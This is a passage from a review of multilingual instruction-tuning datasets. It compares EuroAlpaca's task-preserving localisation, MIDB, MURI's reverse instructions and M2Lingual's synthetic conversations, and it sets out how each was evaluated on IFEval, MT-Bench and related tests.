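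Some of the repairs have drawbacks. In the true-or-false example, consistent Spanish labels would serve most Spanish speakers better than English ones, which matter mainly when a program expects them. One Icelandic fill-in-the-blank exercise keeps both the sentence and the answer in English, so the task works but the model gets no Icelandic answer to learn from. A Catalan haiku that illustrates rebuilding has lines of four, seven and four syllables, although the English original follows the usual five, seven and five.

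### The pipeline

Sant and colleagues call their approach task-preserving localisation. They want a version of each example that keeps the task, its explicit constraints, its difficulty and the fit between question and answer, even if the wording changes. They began with the 51,760 examples of Alpaca Cleaned, a corrected edition of Alpaca. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, makes most of the decisions:

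1. Gemma labels the type of task, such as summarisation or coding, and the subject.
2. It decides whether field-by-field translation would keep the task intact. Fixed rules can overrule it and reject examples that involve rhymes, idioms or spelling.
3. For each example that passes, it decides which of the three fields to translate and which to leave alone. Fixed rules can change these decisions too.
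4. NLLB-3.3B, the open translation model that the Aya project had also used, translates the chosen fields. Gemma writes a new equivalent of each example that failed the second step.
5. Gemma reads every complete example and corrects bad grammar, literal phrasing, mixed languages, and answers that don't fit their instructions.

The second and third steps sorted the examples as follows:

| Treatment | Examples | Share |
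|---|---|---|
| Translate every field | 27,946 | 54.0% |
| Keep at least one field unchanged | 12,726 | 24.6% |
| Rebuild the example | 11,088 | 21.4% |

English grammar and spelling exercises make up 42.3% of the rebuilt examples, constraints on letters or characters 21.4%, word and line counts 9.5%, and rhymes and other sounds 5.8%. The rest include idioms, puns and tasks specific to English.

Translation would probably break fewer than 21.4% of the examples. The prompt told Gemma to reject an example when in doubt, and the software also sent an example for rebuilding if it could not read Gemma's decision. The share also depends on the dataset, because a collection of arithmetic problems would contain few rhymes or spelling exercises.

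The pipeline deliberately left the answer untranslated in about a quarter of the examples that passed the second step (10,493 of 40,672). Before validation, a fifth of the whole dataset therefore had answers in English, code or some other untranslated form.

### IFEval: constraints that a program can check

Finding out whether broken examples matter requires a test of whether models do exactly what the user asks. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced the most common one, IFEval. It has 541 English prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as writing at least 400 words, including a certain keyword, using no commas, giving exactly three bullet points or answering entirely in one language. A simple program can check these constraints, so the test doesn't need human graders or an LLM judge.

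The strict version checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds that sentence, the formatting marks make it fail. The loose version therefore checks eight forms of the answer: the original, and copies with one or more of the formatting marks, first line, and last line removed. The answer passes if any form meets the constraint. This can let through a wrong answer, such as one that fits its word limit only without its first line.

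IFEval can count either constraints or whole prompts. A model that meets two of three constraints in a prompt scores 67% by the first method and zero by the second. Under the strict version in 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints but met every constraint in only 76.9% of prompts.

The program checks only the constraints. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. A short answer with the wrong name would pass.

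Sant and colleagues assembled European-IFEval, which covers 50 languages, from existing versions of this test. Native speakers or professional translators had prepared the versions in ten languages, and ten more came from Marco-Bench-MIF, a localised test that people had checked. For the other 30, a language model had translated and adapted the English prompts.

### The 600 finetuning runs

Sant and colleagues used four finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Tiny Aya Global, Phi-4-mini, Ministral 3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They finetuned each model separately in each of the 50 languages on three versions of the data, 600 runs in total. For the first version, NLLB translated every field directly. The second, called "task-preserved", was the output of the pipeline's fourth step, and the third was the output of the whole pipeline. Every run used LoRA, the same settings and the same 50,760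 underlying examples.

Besides European-IFEval, they used the Aya Evaluation Suite, for which they had reference answers in 36 of the languages. They compared the models' answers with the references using ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Before finetuning | Direct translation | Task-preserved | Full pipeline |
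|---|---|---|---|---|
| European-IFEval, mean | 0.309 | 0.217 | 0.312 | 0.349 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 0.421 | 0.295 | 0.446 | 0.499 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.258 | 0.192 | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.253 | 0.187 | 0.277 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.305 | 0.196 | 0.263 | 0.310 |
| ROUGE-L, mean | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| BERTScore, mean | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.862 | 0.870 |

Direct translation made all four models worse at meeting constraints and lowered their mean accuracy by 30%. The full pipeline beat direct translation in all 200 combinations of model and language, and the task-preserved data did so in 199. Each combination had only one run per dataset, so differences in a single language may be noise, but chance can't explain such a uniform pattern.

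The improvement over the starting models is much smaller, averaging 0.040. Nearly half of it comes from Tiny Aya, while Llama gained only 0.006. A developer who already has a finished model would therefore get little from this data, apart from avoiding the damage that direct translation does.

### Why the two measures disagree

Finetuning on direct translations brought models' answers closer to the references, as measured by ROUGE-L, but made the models worse at following instructions. The scores probably rose because ROUGE-L depends heavily on length and format. Finished models tend to write long, heavily formatted answers, and finetuning on any version of Alpaca probably makes them shorter and plainer, like the references. Tiny Aya's score more than doubled, from 0.103 to 0.228, but flawed translations are unlikely to have doubled the quality of its answers.

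IFEval scores whether a response follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a reference, and directly translated data contains many answers that break their own instructions. Training on an answer that gives the seven-letter *vestido* as a five-letter word teaches a model to ignore letter counts. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model can meet every constraint in clumsy Finnish or write pleasant Finnish that ignores the request.

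*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found a similar split without any translation. Finetuning on a selected part of a dataset improved models' knowledge and the quality of their answers, but models trained on the full dataset did better on IFEval. The paper's explanation is that following instructions depends more on the amount and coverage of the data than on its quality. The European results complicate this explanation, because mean accuracy differed by 0.132 between two datasets with the same number of examples. IFEval accuracy may depend more on whether the training answers obey their instructions than on other kinds of quality.

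### How much of the gain comes from preserving the task

Direct translation may not have caused all of the damage attributed to it. All four models had already been instruction-tuned, and further finetuning can undo some of that tuning, as it did for the Instruct models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested. Finetuning the four models on the original English Alpaca would have shown how much accuracy they lose without any translation.

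This problem does not affect comparisons between the three versions of the data, but the choice of translator does. NLLB-3.3B dates from 2022, and Gemma 4 31B is four years newer and more than nine times as large. Direct translation and the task-preserved version treat 54% of the examples identically, so the task-preserved version's gain of 0.095 must come from the other 46%. Those examples may be better because their tasks work, or because Gemma writes better than NLLB and the untranslated fields contain no translation errors. A fairer baseline would have had Gemma translate every field directly.

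Validation, in which Gemma could edit every example, added another 0.037. Gemma was prompted to check the number of items, capital letters, required and forbidden words, exact phrases and the language of the answer, which are the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Users make such requests, so checking them is a reasonable way to improve the data, but models may have gained less on instructions that a program can't check.

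The comparison with Okapi suggests that the translator matters a great deal. ChatGPT translated Okapi's examples without rebuilding any of them. Sant and colleagues finetuned the same four models on Okapi's Alpaca portion. On the 17 languages that the datasets share, Okapi scored 0.377 on European-IFEval and EuroAlpaca 0.397, while NLLB's direct translations averaged only about 0.24. A better translator thus closed most of the gap without a separate step to preserve the task, although ChatGPT may have preserved some tasks even though it wasn't instructed to. EuroAlpaca had a larger lead over MITS, a version of Alpaca translated by Google's system, scoring 0.359 to 0.289 over 38 languages.

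Bactrian-X did better than EuroAlpaca on their 20 shared languages, scoring 0.401 against 0.385. GPT-3.5 answered Bactrian-X's translated instructions directly, so even a damaged instruction could get a fitting answer. If translation removed a grammar mistake, for example, GPT-3.5 could reply that the sentence was already correct. But EuroAlpaca's models came closer to the reference answers, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.232 against 0.217. EuroAlpaca's examples also match more closely across languages, which is useful for experiments. A developer who only wants a model that follows instructions, though, might do as well by translating the instructions and having a strong current model answer them.

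The pipeline also depends on how well Gemma handles each language, and 14 of the 50 are low-resource, including Latgalian, Lombard and Friulian. Sant and colleagues inspected only a small sample of the data by hand and report no evaluation in which speakers read the finetuned models' answers.

### Training a model to repair translations

In *MIDB*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to repair existing translations instead of preventing the errors. At Huawei, 23 language experts spent more than 485 working days revising about 36,800 examples from machine-translated versions of Alpaca in 16 languages. Of these revisions, 22.9% mainly improved the content, 24.4% corrected the translation and 52.7% adapted the example to local language or culture. These percentages describe only the revisions, so they don't mean that half of all translated examples need cultural changes. In one example, the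 translation system had translated the word "if" inside code. In another, the answer to a Japanese request for three common punctuation marks gave English ones.

Liu and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to turn each original translation into the experts' version, using only the 30% of examples that the experts had changed most. The resulting model, MIDB, rewrote all 52,000 translated Alpaca examples in each language. To test the result, they finetuned the base model Llama 3 8B on the original translations and on the rewritten ones.

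Experts compared the two models' answers in six languages without knowing which model had written them. The score was

1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons

so anything above 1 favours the rewritten data. Scores ranged from 1.28 to 1.88. On BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, accuracy rose in all five languages tested, from 15.0% to 16.9% in Arabic and from 18.5% to 24.2% in Korean. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 19.5%, but this is relative to very low starting scores, and the average gain is 3.8 percentage points.

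Part of the experts' preference may reflect longer answers, since MIDB is prompted to make examples more specific and detailed, and the reviewers remarked on the extra detail. The evaluation also doesn't show whether MIDB can repair the kinds of examples that EuroAlpaca rebuilds. It includes no test like IFEval, and Liu and colleagues list code and structured outputs among the things MIDB does not yet handle. MIDB receives only the translated example, so if translation has removed a grammar mistake, MIDB would have to guess that there had been one and make up a replacement.

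### The source of the 30% error rate

Liu and colleagues argue that translated data needs repair, citing an average error rate of around 30% for Google Translate's versions of Alpaca in five low-resource languages. They attribute the figure to *LLMs Beyond English* (Lai, Mesgar and Fraser, 2024), which extended Alpaca to 100 languages.

The quality check in that work does not give an error rate. Lai, Mesgar and Fraser took 100 answers in each of ten languages and translated them back into English to calculate BLEU scores. They also turned each answer and the original English answer into vectors and measured how similar these were, as an estimate of how much meaning had survived:

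| Languages | BLEU | Similarity to the English answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi | 75.98 | 0.85 |
| Armenian, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi | 43.03 | 0.59 |

The second similarity score is 31% lower than the first, which may be where the 30% comes from. If so, the 30% is a difference between two averages, not the share of translations that were wrong. The low-resource answers could all be slightly inaccurate, or some could be perfect and others useless. The encoder that produces the vectors may also be less reliable in Kannada than in French, and back-translation adds errors. In addition, ChatGPT wrote the answers in the high-resource languages, while Google Translate produced the others. The results suggest that quality was lower in the second group, but Lai, Mesgar and Fraser considered it good enough for their purpose.

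### Translated tests can also be broken

The same faults can affect the tests. If a translated prompt asks for capital letters in Chinese, which has none, no model can comply. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts IFEval to 30 languages, changing constraints that don't suit a language's script and replacing foreign references. A story about Thanksgiving could become one about Diwali for Indian readers. Professional translators corrected the initial machine translations, and the finished prompts went through two rounds of human review.

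Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the more than 20 models they tested, averaged 90.3% in English, 84.4% in German and 62.3% in Yoruba. Low scores in languages like Yoruba could come from the models or from the test. To separate these causes, Zeng and colleagues made a plain machine translation and a localised version of the test in Arabic, Chinese, Malay, Spanish and Yoruba.

Their summary reports that machine-translated tests underestimate accuracy by 7% to 22%, but the gaps in the detailed discussion are generally smaller. Results on the localised and translated prompts differed little in Arabic or Chinese. In Yoruba, the models met every constraint in an average of 22.13% of the localised prompts and 19.77% of the translated ones, a gap of 2.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger gap in Yoruba, at 7.1%. The discussion mentions no gap of 22%, and that figure may come from confusion with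 the 22.13% average.

Bad translation therefore explains only a small part of Yoruba's low scores, since the models still scored far lower in Yoruba than in German after the test was localised. It also seems unlikely to have changed the ranking of the three datasets on European-IFEval. A language model translated that test into thirty of its languages, and those translations may well contain impossible prompts, but such prompts would lower the scores of models trained on any of the three datasets.

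## Instructions derived from existing texts: MURI

Translated datasets need repairs because their answers were originally in another language. The reverse instructions method takes a text that people wrote in the target language as the answer and has a model write a request for it. MURI (Multilingual Reverse Instructions) applies this method to 194 languages. Models trained on the resulting data did well on classification and exams but gave poor open-ended answers in low-resource languages.

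### Working backwards from the answer

Köksal, Schick and colleagues introduced the method for English in *LongForm* (2023). They took 15,000 passages from web pages and Wikipedia and asked GPT-3 what kind of instruction each could answer. For a passage on how African teams qualified for the 2006 football World Cup, GPT-3 wrote a request to explain the qualification process.

This requires a model that can read the passage and write an instruction in the same language, which few models could do in low-resource languages. Köksal and colleagues therefore added translation in both directions:

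1. They sampled about 1.55 million Wikipedia articles and 1.08 million documents from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text in 167 languages.
2. MADLAD-400-3B, an open translation model that supports 400 languages, translated each document into English.
3. Mixtral-8×7B read the English version and four worked examples, and wrote an instruction that the document would answer.
4. MADLAD translated the instruction back into the document's language.
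5. Filters removed hateful content, duplicates and pairs whose two halves were in different languages. They also removed instructions containing "summarize" or "translate", which often referred to a text that wasn't there.

About 1.72 million pairs remained, or 65% of the sampled documents.

One pair is in Bavarian, a low-resource language with no standard spelling. The original text begins *Pädaschduaf oda Pädasduaf (kuaz: P'dorf), offiziö Perchtoldsdorf, is a Moaktgmoa*, and describes a market town in the Austrian district of Mödling. Mixtral wrote something like "Describe the history of Perchtoldsdorf" from the English translation, and MADLAD translated that instruction as *Beschreibn Sie die Geschichte von Pädaschduaf*. Apart from the place name and the spelling of the verb, this is Standard German. The pair combines this instruction with the original text, so the model is trained to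 answer a near-German request in Bavarian.

The original text is also flawed, because it gives the town's population as *mit Einwohna (Stand)*, "with inhabitants (as of)", without the number or the date. The software that extracted the text probably dropped them, and a model trained on this pair learns to omit them too.

### Why translation errors do less harm here

The hardest part of making an example in a low-resource language is writing a long, natural answer, and in MURI people have already done that. The English translation only has to be good enough for Mixtral to work out a suitable request, and the translation back usually covers only a sentence or two. Köksal and colleagues report how well MADLAD does in each direction. The scores are on chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

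| Resource level | Languages tested | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 9 | 45.5 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 75 | 51.5 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 17 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 23 | 63.0 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 64.1 | 58.8 |
| 5 (highest) | 6 | 63.3 | 53.9 |

Translation from English is worse than translation into English at every level, but MURI uses it only for instructions, where clumsy wording does little harm. A model trained on a wrong instruction can still learn to answer a different question. In one German pair, the text is about *Übersäuerung* (an excess of acid in the body), but the instruction is about *Übersättigung* (oversaturation).

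MURI needs no annotators. Köksal and colleagues also describe it as needing no existing multilingual model, which is true only if translation models don't count. It does not need a model that writes the low-resource language fluently. *InstructLR* (2025) does need a model with at least basic ability in the language, because the model writes both the instruction and the answer in it, and without that ability the output is unusable.

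### The dataset and its ratings

Köksal and colleagues added 54,578 how-to articles from WikiHow, with their titles as instructions, and 455,472 examples from existing datasets such as xP3. The full dataset, MURI-IT, has 2,228,499 pairs in 200 languages, with 64% of the pairs in low-resource languages. They believed this was the broadest coverage of any multilingual instruction dataset, although xP3x covers 277 languages. Many of the subjects in MURI-IT are local, such as the Al-Azhar Mosque in Arabic and embroidery techniques in Japanese.

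Native speakers of 13 languages rated 100 reverse-instruction pairs per language. The first four columns show ratings from 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language | Answer fits instruction | Instruction is correct | Answer is correct | Instruction gives enough information | Not phrased as a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 60% |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 11% |
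| Dutch | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 8% |
| English | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 4% |
| French | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 6% |
| German | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3% |
| Korean | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 3% |
| Persian | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 7% |
| Swedish | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 2% |
| Turkish | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 2% |
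| Ukrainian | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 6% |
| Vietnamese | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 5% |

In every language except Bavarian, the machine-made instructions scored higher for correctness than the human-written answers. The guidelines told raters to deduct points for links and footers that the filters had missed, so the lower scores don't mean that people write worse than MADLAD translates. For example, an English answer to a question about a marketing product opens with "mandy quotes billy and mandy", apparently a stray page heading. Another problem was mismatched language varieties, as in a Chinese pair with an instruction in Mandarin with simplified characters and an answer in a Wu dialect with traditional ones.

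Bavarian is the only clearly low-resource language among the 13 rated. Its raters found that 60% of the instructions weren't phrased as requests, compared with about 5% on average in the other 12 languages. The ratings therefore give little evidence about quality in the languages that make up most of the dataset.

### Models trained on MURI-IT

Köksal and colleagues created MURI-101 by finetuning mT5 on the part of MURI-IT in mT5's 101 languages. mT0 and the Aya model were also finetuned from mT5. On machine-translated MMLU in 31 languages, MURI-101 averaged 36.0%, compared with 28.8% for Okapi's models, 31.5% for mT0 and 37.3% for Aya. Aya scored higher than MURI-101 in every language except Malayalam and Vietnamese, but it was trained on much more data. MURI-101's lead over mT0 may come partly from the existing datasets in MURI-IT, which include 100,000 English examples from Flan.

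On open-ended requests in 21 languages, Command R+ rated MURI-101's answers better than mT0's 59% of the time and worse 28% of the time. But mT0 is a weak baseline here because its answers are very short. Köksal and colleagues did not compare MURI-101 with Aya on these requests.

They did compare the two kinds of data in a smaller experiment. In each of ten languages, including Welsh, Khmer and Kazakh, they finetuned mT5 on up to 15,000 examples from MURI-IT, up to 15,000 from the Aya Collection, or both. None of the ten languages has examples written by Aya's volunteers, so the Aya examples were translations. One test was to sort Bible verses into six topics. In the other, Llama 3 70B compared the models' answers to everyday requests with answers that people had written in English:

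| Finetuning data | Verses sorted correctly | Answers preferred to human ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | – |
| Aya | 35.1% | 3.4% |
| MURI-IT | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| Both | 37.2% | 3.8% |

Models trained on MURI-IT did slightly better on classification than models trained on translated data, but much worse on open-ended answers. In half of the languages, including Bulgarian and Slovenian, the MURI-IT models won less than 1% of the comparisons.

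The open-ended test put MURI-IT at a disadvantage in two ways. As with Okapi's rankings, the judge was given only English translations of the answers, so its scores could not reflect how natural the Welsh or Khmer was, which is the main thing that human-written text should improve. The requests also came from Dolly, and the Aya Collection includes translated Dolly examples, so the Aya models had probably been trained on similar tasks. All three kinds of data led to poor answers, though, and Köksal and colleagues suspect that the main limitation was mT5, which dates from 2020.

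### More data in fewer languages

Indurthi and colleagues published a very similar method two months after MURI first appeared. They also translate native text into English, generate an instruction for it and translate the instruction back, but they cover only Telugu, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish, with more than 500,000 pairs in each. MURI's reverse instructions average about 8,900 pairs per language.

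Their main addition is a quality score. Llama 3 70B, which also writes the instructions, rates each English pair from 1 to 5 on how well the text would serve as an assistant's answer. Keeping only pairs that scored at least 3 worked best for summarisation, and stricter thresholds left too little data.

Some of their prompts also specify a task, such as writing a multiple-choice question, a mathematics problem or a longer article that the text could summarise, whereas MURI's prompt only requests an instruction that the text could answer. In one case, the native text was a short Telugu news item about heavy rain in Hyderabad. Llama generated a long, made-up article about the rain, and the instruction became a request to summarise it. MURI's filter would have removed this instruction.

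They finetuned Llama-3-8B on this data and on two larger mixtures from the Aya project. The table shows averages over the four languages, except that MMLU leaves out Japanese:

| Training data | Pairs | Summarisation (ROUGE) | Translation from English (BLEU) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-heavy Aya mixture | 6.1 million | 25.2 | 25.6 | – |
| Translation-heavy Aya mixture | 10.7 million | 24.7 | 25.0 | 39.5% |
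| Reverse instructions | 2.2 million | 29.0 | 28.6 | 42.2% |

The model trained on the new data scored highest on every test, with far fewer training examples. All three models started from the same base, but the new data included generated summarization and multiple-choice tasks that resembled two of the tests, which may account for part of the gain. Natural wording probably explains little of the gain on MMLU, because multiple-choice answers can contain almost no wording, as in one published Japanese example whose entire "native" answer is the letter B.

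Indurthi and colleagues did not test everyday requests, where MURI-IT did worst. Their results show that reverse instructions can beat translated data on structured tasks when there is plenty of native text to filter, but they don't show whether the resulting model is a better assistant.

### Texts that nobody wrote as answers

Web pages and encyclopedia articles are rarely written like replies to a request. In one example from *LongForm*, a blogger praises pizza rolls, and the generated instruction is "Describe your favorite snack food." The text answers the instruction, but training on the pair teaches a model to claim a personal taste in snacks.

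*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference between web texts and model-written answers in English using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Two sets of answers from Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.96 against each other, while web texts scored 0.03 against the model's answers to the same instructions.

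They then had the chat model rewrite the web texts as better answers. Llama 2 70B, finetuned on 51,200 filtered pairs, had a win rate of 87.4% against an older OpenAI model with the original texts and 91.7% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting also worked better than having the chat model answer without seeing the text, so the web texts were useful. In a low-resource language, though, rewriting would require a model fluent in that language, and MURI was designed to work without one.

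Extracting the useful part of a text is more practical, because the model mainly has to read. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) matches English documents to about 18 million templates based on real users' queries. A model then copies the passages that answer the query and may add a few words, but at least 80% of the answer must come from the document.

In *LuxInstruct*, Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) also derive instructions from existing texts, but in Luxembourgish. They found that GPT-4.1-mini could read the language well enough to pick out coherent passages but could not write it reliably. They therefore had it write the instructions in English, which makes both of MURI's translation steps unnecessary. With eight example pairs in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B's Luxembourgish answers scored two to four points higher out of 100 when the instructions were in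 English rather than Luxembourgish. This was a test of prompting with 50 requests, so it doesn't show that finetuning would have the same effect.

Finetuning with English instructions did work in *X-Instruction* (Li, Yang et al., 2024), which paired web texts in ten languages with generated English instructions and filtered the pairs in three rounds. In Bengali, Swahili and Urdu, GPT-4 rated the answers of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models above ChatGPT's in 55.0% of comparisons, against 44.2% for models trained on Bactrian-X. The X-Instruction models kept about 91% of their answer quality when requests came in the language of the answer instead of English. MURI-IT's poor open-ended results are therefore not inherent in the method, although the two evaluations used different base models, judges and opposing models. The texts still needed cleaning, since reviewers accepted only 80.7%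 as answers, and navigation bars were the most common problem.

### Little text, reasoning or dialogue

Reverse instructions can't produce more answers than a language has texts. In MURI-IT, 33 languages have fewer than 1,000 examples each. Many of these languages also have poor translation systems, so more of their instructions are likely to be wrong.

Newer models could replace MADLAD, but most of them still have difficulty with low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated texts through chains of languages and measured the percentage that reached a set quality score. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, averaged 97.0% in chains of higher-resource languages and 59.2% in chains of African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 32.0% in the second group.

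Existing texts also contain few examples of some things an assistant has to do. An encyclopedia article gives conclusions without the steps that led to them, and it contains no answers to follow-up questions. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a synthetic training set, found that text derived from Wikipedia scored low on signs of reasoning, and Wikipedia supplies 60% of MURI's reverse instructions. The step-by-step reasoning examples that Köksal and colleagues added from Flan are all in English, and the conversations they added from OpenAssistant come to only 9,486 pairs in ten languages.

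Examples written by a model can fill this gap in languages where the model performs well enough. *UPDESH*, a synthetic dataset of 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages, includes reasoning tasks and multi-turn conversations.

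## A fully synthetic dataset in 70 languages: M2Lingual

M2Lingual provides conversations, which are hard to extract from existing texts. Maheshwary and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow took about 14,000 examples from the Aya project and had GPT-4 expand them into 175,000 conversations, 75,000 of them with more than one turn. Models trained on M2Lingual did about as well on a translated chat test as models trained on real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and did better in six low-resource languages. However, GPT-4 also graded the chat answers, and some important results changed between the 2024 preprint and the 2025 published version.

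### How GPT-4 expanded the seeds

M2Lingual uses instruction evolution, or Evol-Instruct, a method introduced in 2023 by WizardLM, an English-language project. A language model rewrites an existing request to make it harder, for example by requiring more steps of reasoning. Alpaca instead used a model to generate new requests from a few examples, which tends to produce repetitive ones. Rewriting gives a developer more control, because each new request is made by changing a known one in a specified way.

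Maheshwary and colleagues found the original rewriting prompts too general for tasks such as explaining a joke, so they drew up separate lists for different tasks. The construction had three steps:

1. They took 100 examples in each of 70 languages from the volunteer-written Aya Dataset (7,000 seeds). From the much larger Aya Collection, they took six examples per language for each of 17 tasks (6 × 70 × 17 = 7,140 seeds). The total was 14,140.
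2. GPT-4 rewrote each Aya Dataset seed in six ways (42,000 requests) and each Aya Collection seed in nine (64,260), then answered the new requests. Some calls to GPT-4 timed out and a filter removed repetitive text, which left 94,948 of the planned 106,260 examples.
3. GPT-4 added follow-up requests to some of these examples and answered those too, which produced 71,395 longer conversations.

The six general rewrites change a request's script or dialect, shorten it, deepen it, make it more concrete, or require reasoning in several steps. The task-specific rewrites, which GPT-4 helped to devise, are more unusual. For example, they can add slang or a second punchline to a joke, or remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question. Four of the nine prompts for step-by-step reasoning describe the wrong task (judging whether two sentences are paraphrases), presumably because someone copied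 them from another list.

These steps add up to 180,483 examples. The preprint gives a total of 182,000, apparently because its sum starts from 15,100 seeds instead of 14,140. Maheshwary and colleagues released files with 173,672 rows, close to the published figure of 175,000. There are probably fewer distinct requests, because the longer conversations open with rewritten requests that also seem to appear in the dataset as separate examples.

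The dataset's documentation follows one seed through every stage. It comes from HotpotQA, a set of English questions that require combining facts from different documents:

| Stage | Type of change | Resulting request |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | Where is the regional airline that Jim French used to run based? |
| Rewriting | Combine several facts | Name the airline's base and explain why the location matters for its regional operations |
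| First follow-up | Adjust the output format | Give the answer as concise text |
| Second follow-up | Change the persona | Rephrase the answer as an enthusiastic travel blogger |

GPT-4 correctly answered that the airline was Flybe, based in Exeter, and added a paragraph about the advantages of south-west England. Its other two answers repeated this information at a different length and in a different tone. The conversation therefore teaches a model to revise its own answers, which users often ask for, but adds little new content.

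### Follow-ups written without reading the answer

The follow-ups come from a list of 21 types in four groups. Some continue or redirect the conversation, some refine the answer, some expand the topic, and some test the model's recall of earlier turns. GPT-4 wrote each follow-up from only the rewritten request, with an instruction that the follow-up should make sense whatever the first answer was.

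This can produce odd conversations. In an Italian example from Maheshwary and colleagues, the first follow-up asks for a story as a list of bullet points, and the second asks for the same thing. For another type of follow-up, GPT-4 has to write a complaint that the answer was not good enough in some random respect, without access to the answer. If GPT-4 then apologises and changes a good answer, the example could teach a model to give in to unfounded criticism.

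The Italian example also has a translation error. Its seed contains the phrase *si e'stravolto all'indietro*, roughly "contorted himself backward", which an Italian would not write about a man knocked over by a punch. GPT-4 kept the phrase in its harder version. Maheshwary and colleagues describe M2Lingual as fully synthetic and contrast it with translated datasets, but half of its seeds come from Aya Collection tasks available in parallel in many languages, and Singh and colleagues produced such parallel data by machine translation.

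The joke explanation task shows how translation can weaken a seed example. In the English example, GPT-4 starts from a joke about the police arresting a turkey on suspicion of "foul play" and writes a new one about a software engineer. In most other languages, translating the turkey joke would have lost the pun on "fowl", leaving GPT-4 to start from a joke that doesn't work. A strong model may repair such a seed, but the process doesn't require it to.

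Factual errors can also get through. In a Spanish example, GPT-4 names *Run the Jewels 2* as an album featuring members of the hip-hop collective Odd Future. It then lists the album's songs and guest artists, none of whom belongs to Odd Future.

### Results against six datasets

Maheshwary and colleagues finetuned several base models on M2Lingual and on six other datasets. They used a sample of a million examples from Bactrian-X and 260,000 conversations from WildChat, so the datasets differed in size.

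Their main test was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight subject areas, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10. Professional linguists translated the questions into German, Italian, Spanish, Japanese, Dutch, Portuguese, and two varieties of French. The table gives the average over these languages and English, along with accuracy on the arithmetic test MGSM:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, LLaMA-3-8B | MGSM, Mistral-7B | MGSM, LLaMA-3-8B |
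|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAlpaca | 4.77 | 4.41 | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Aya | 5.18 | 4.95 | 13.9% | 22.1% |
| Bactrian-X | 5.25 | 5.66 | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| OpenAssistant | 5.66 | 5.12 | 16.1% | 17.4% |
| ShareGPT | 5.80 | 6.10 | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| WildChat | 6.53 | 6.75 | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| M2Lingual | 6.54 | 6.74 | 22.0% | 27.4% |

M2Lingual and WildChat tie on MT-Bench, well ahead of the other datasets. With Mistral, the four datasets with longer conversations rank highest, which is unsurprising because MT-Bench includes follow-up questions.

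WildChat, by contrast, consists of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, so its requests reflect what people want from a chatbot. It also contains far more unsuitable material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.6% of WildChat's messages, compared with 0.17% of M2Lingual's, and Maheshwary and colleagues then removed the flagged M2Lingual messages. For a chatbot in major European languages or Japanese, these results give a developer little reason to choose one dataset over the other.

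M2Lingual has a clearer lead in answering questions about a passage, but part of that lead may come from training on similar examples, since MLQA, one of the three tests of this kind, is also one of the 17 tasks that supplied seeds. LLaMA did slightly better on the other two tests when finetuned on the original seeds alone, scoring 77.3 on XQuAD compared with 75.9 for the full dataset. Maheshwary and colleagues suggest that M2Lingual's long answers lower scores on tests that expect a short phrase.

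In summarisation, the result depends on the measure. Among the seven datasets, M2Lingual produced the models whose summaries GPT-4 rated highest, at 3.55 (Mistral) and 3.68 (LLaMA) on a scale from 1 to 5. On the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L, Aya did best with Mistral (12.5, against 10.4 for M2Lingual) and MultiAlpaca did best with LLaMA (11.0, against 8.9). Maheshwary and colleagues point out that ROUGE-L penalises long summaries, but GPT-4 may favour summaries written in its own style.

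The advantage over WildChat in chat appears only with the smallest model:

| Base model | M2Lingual | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 4.27 | 2.59 |
| Qwen-4B | 4.23 | 4.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.54 | 6.53 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.74 | 6.75 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6.08 | 6.00 |

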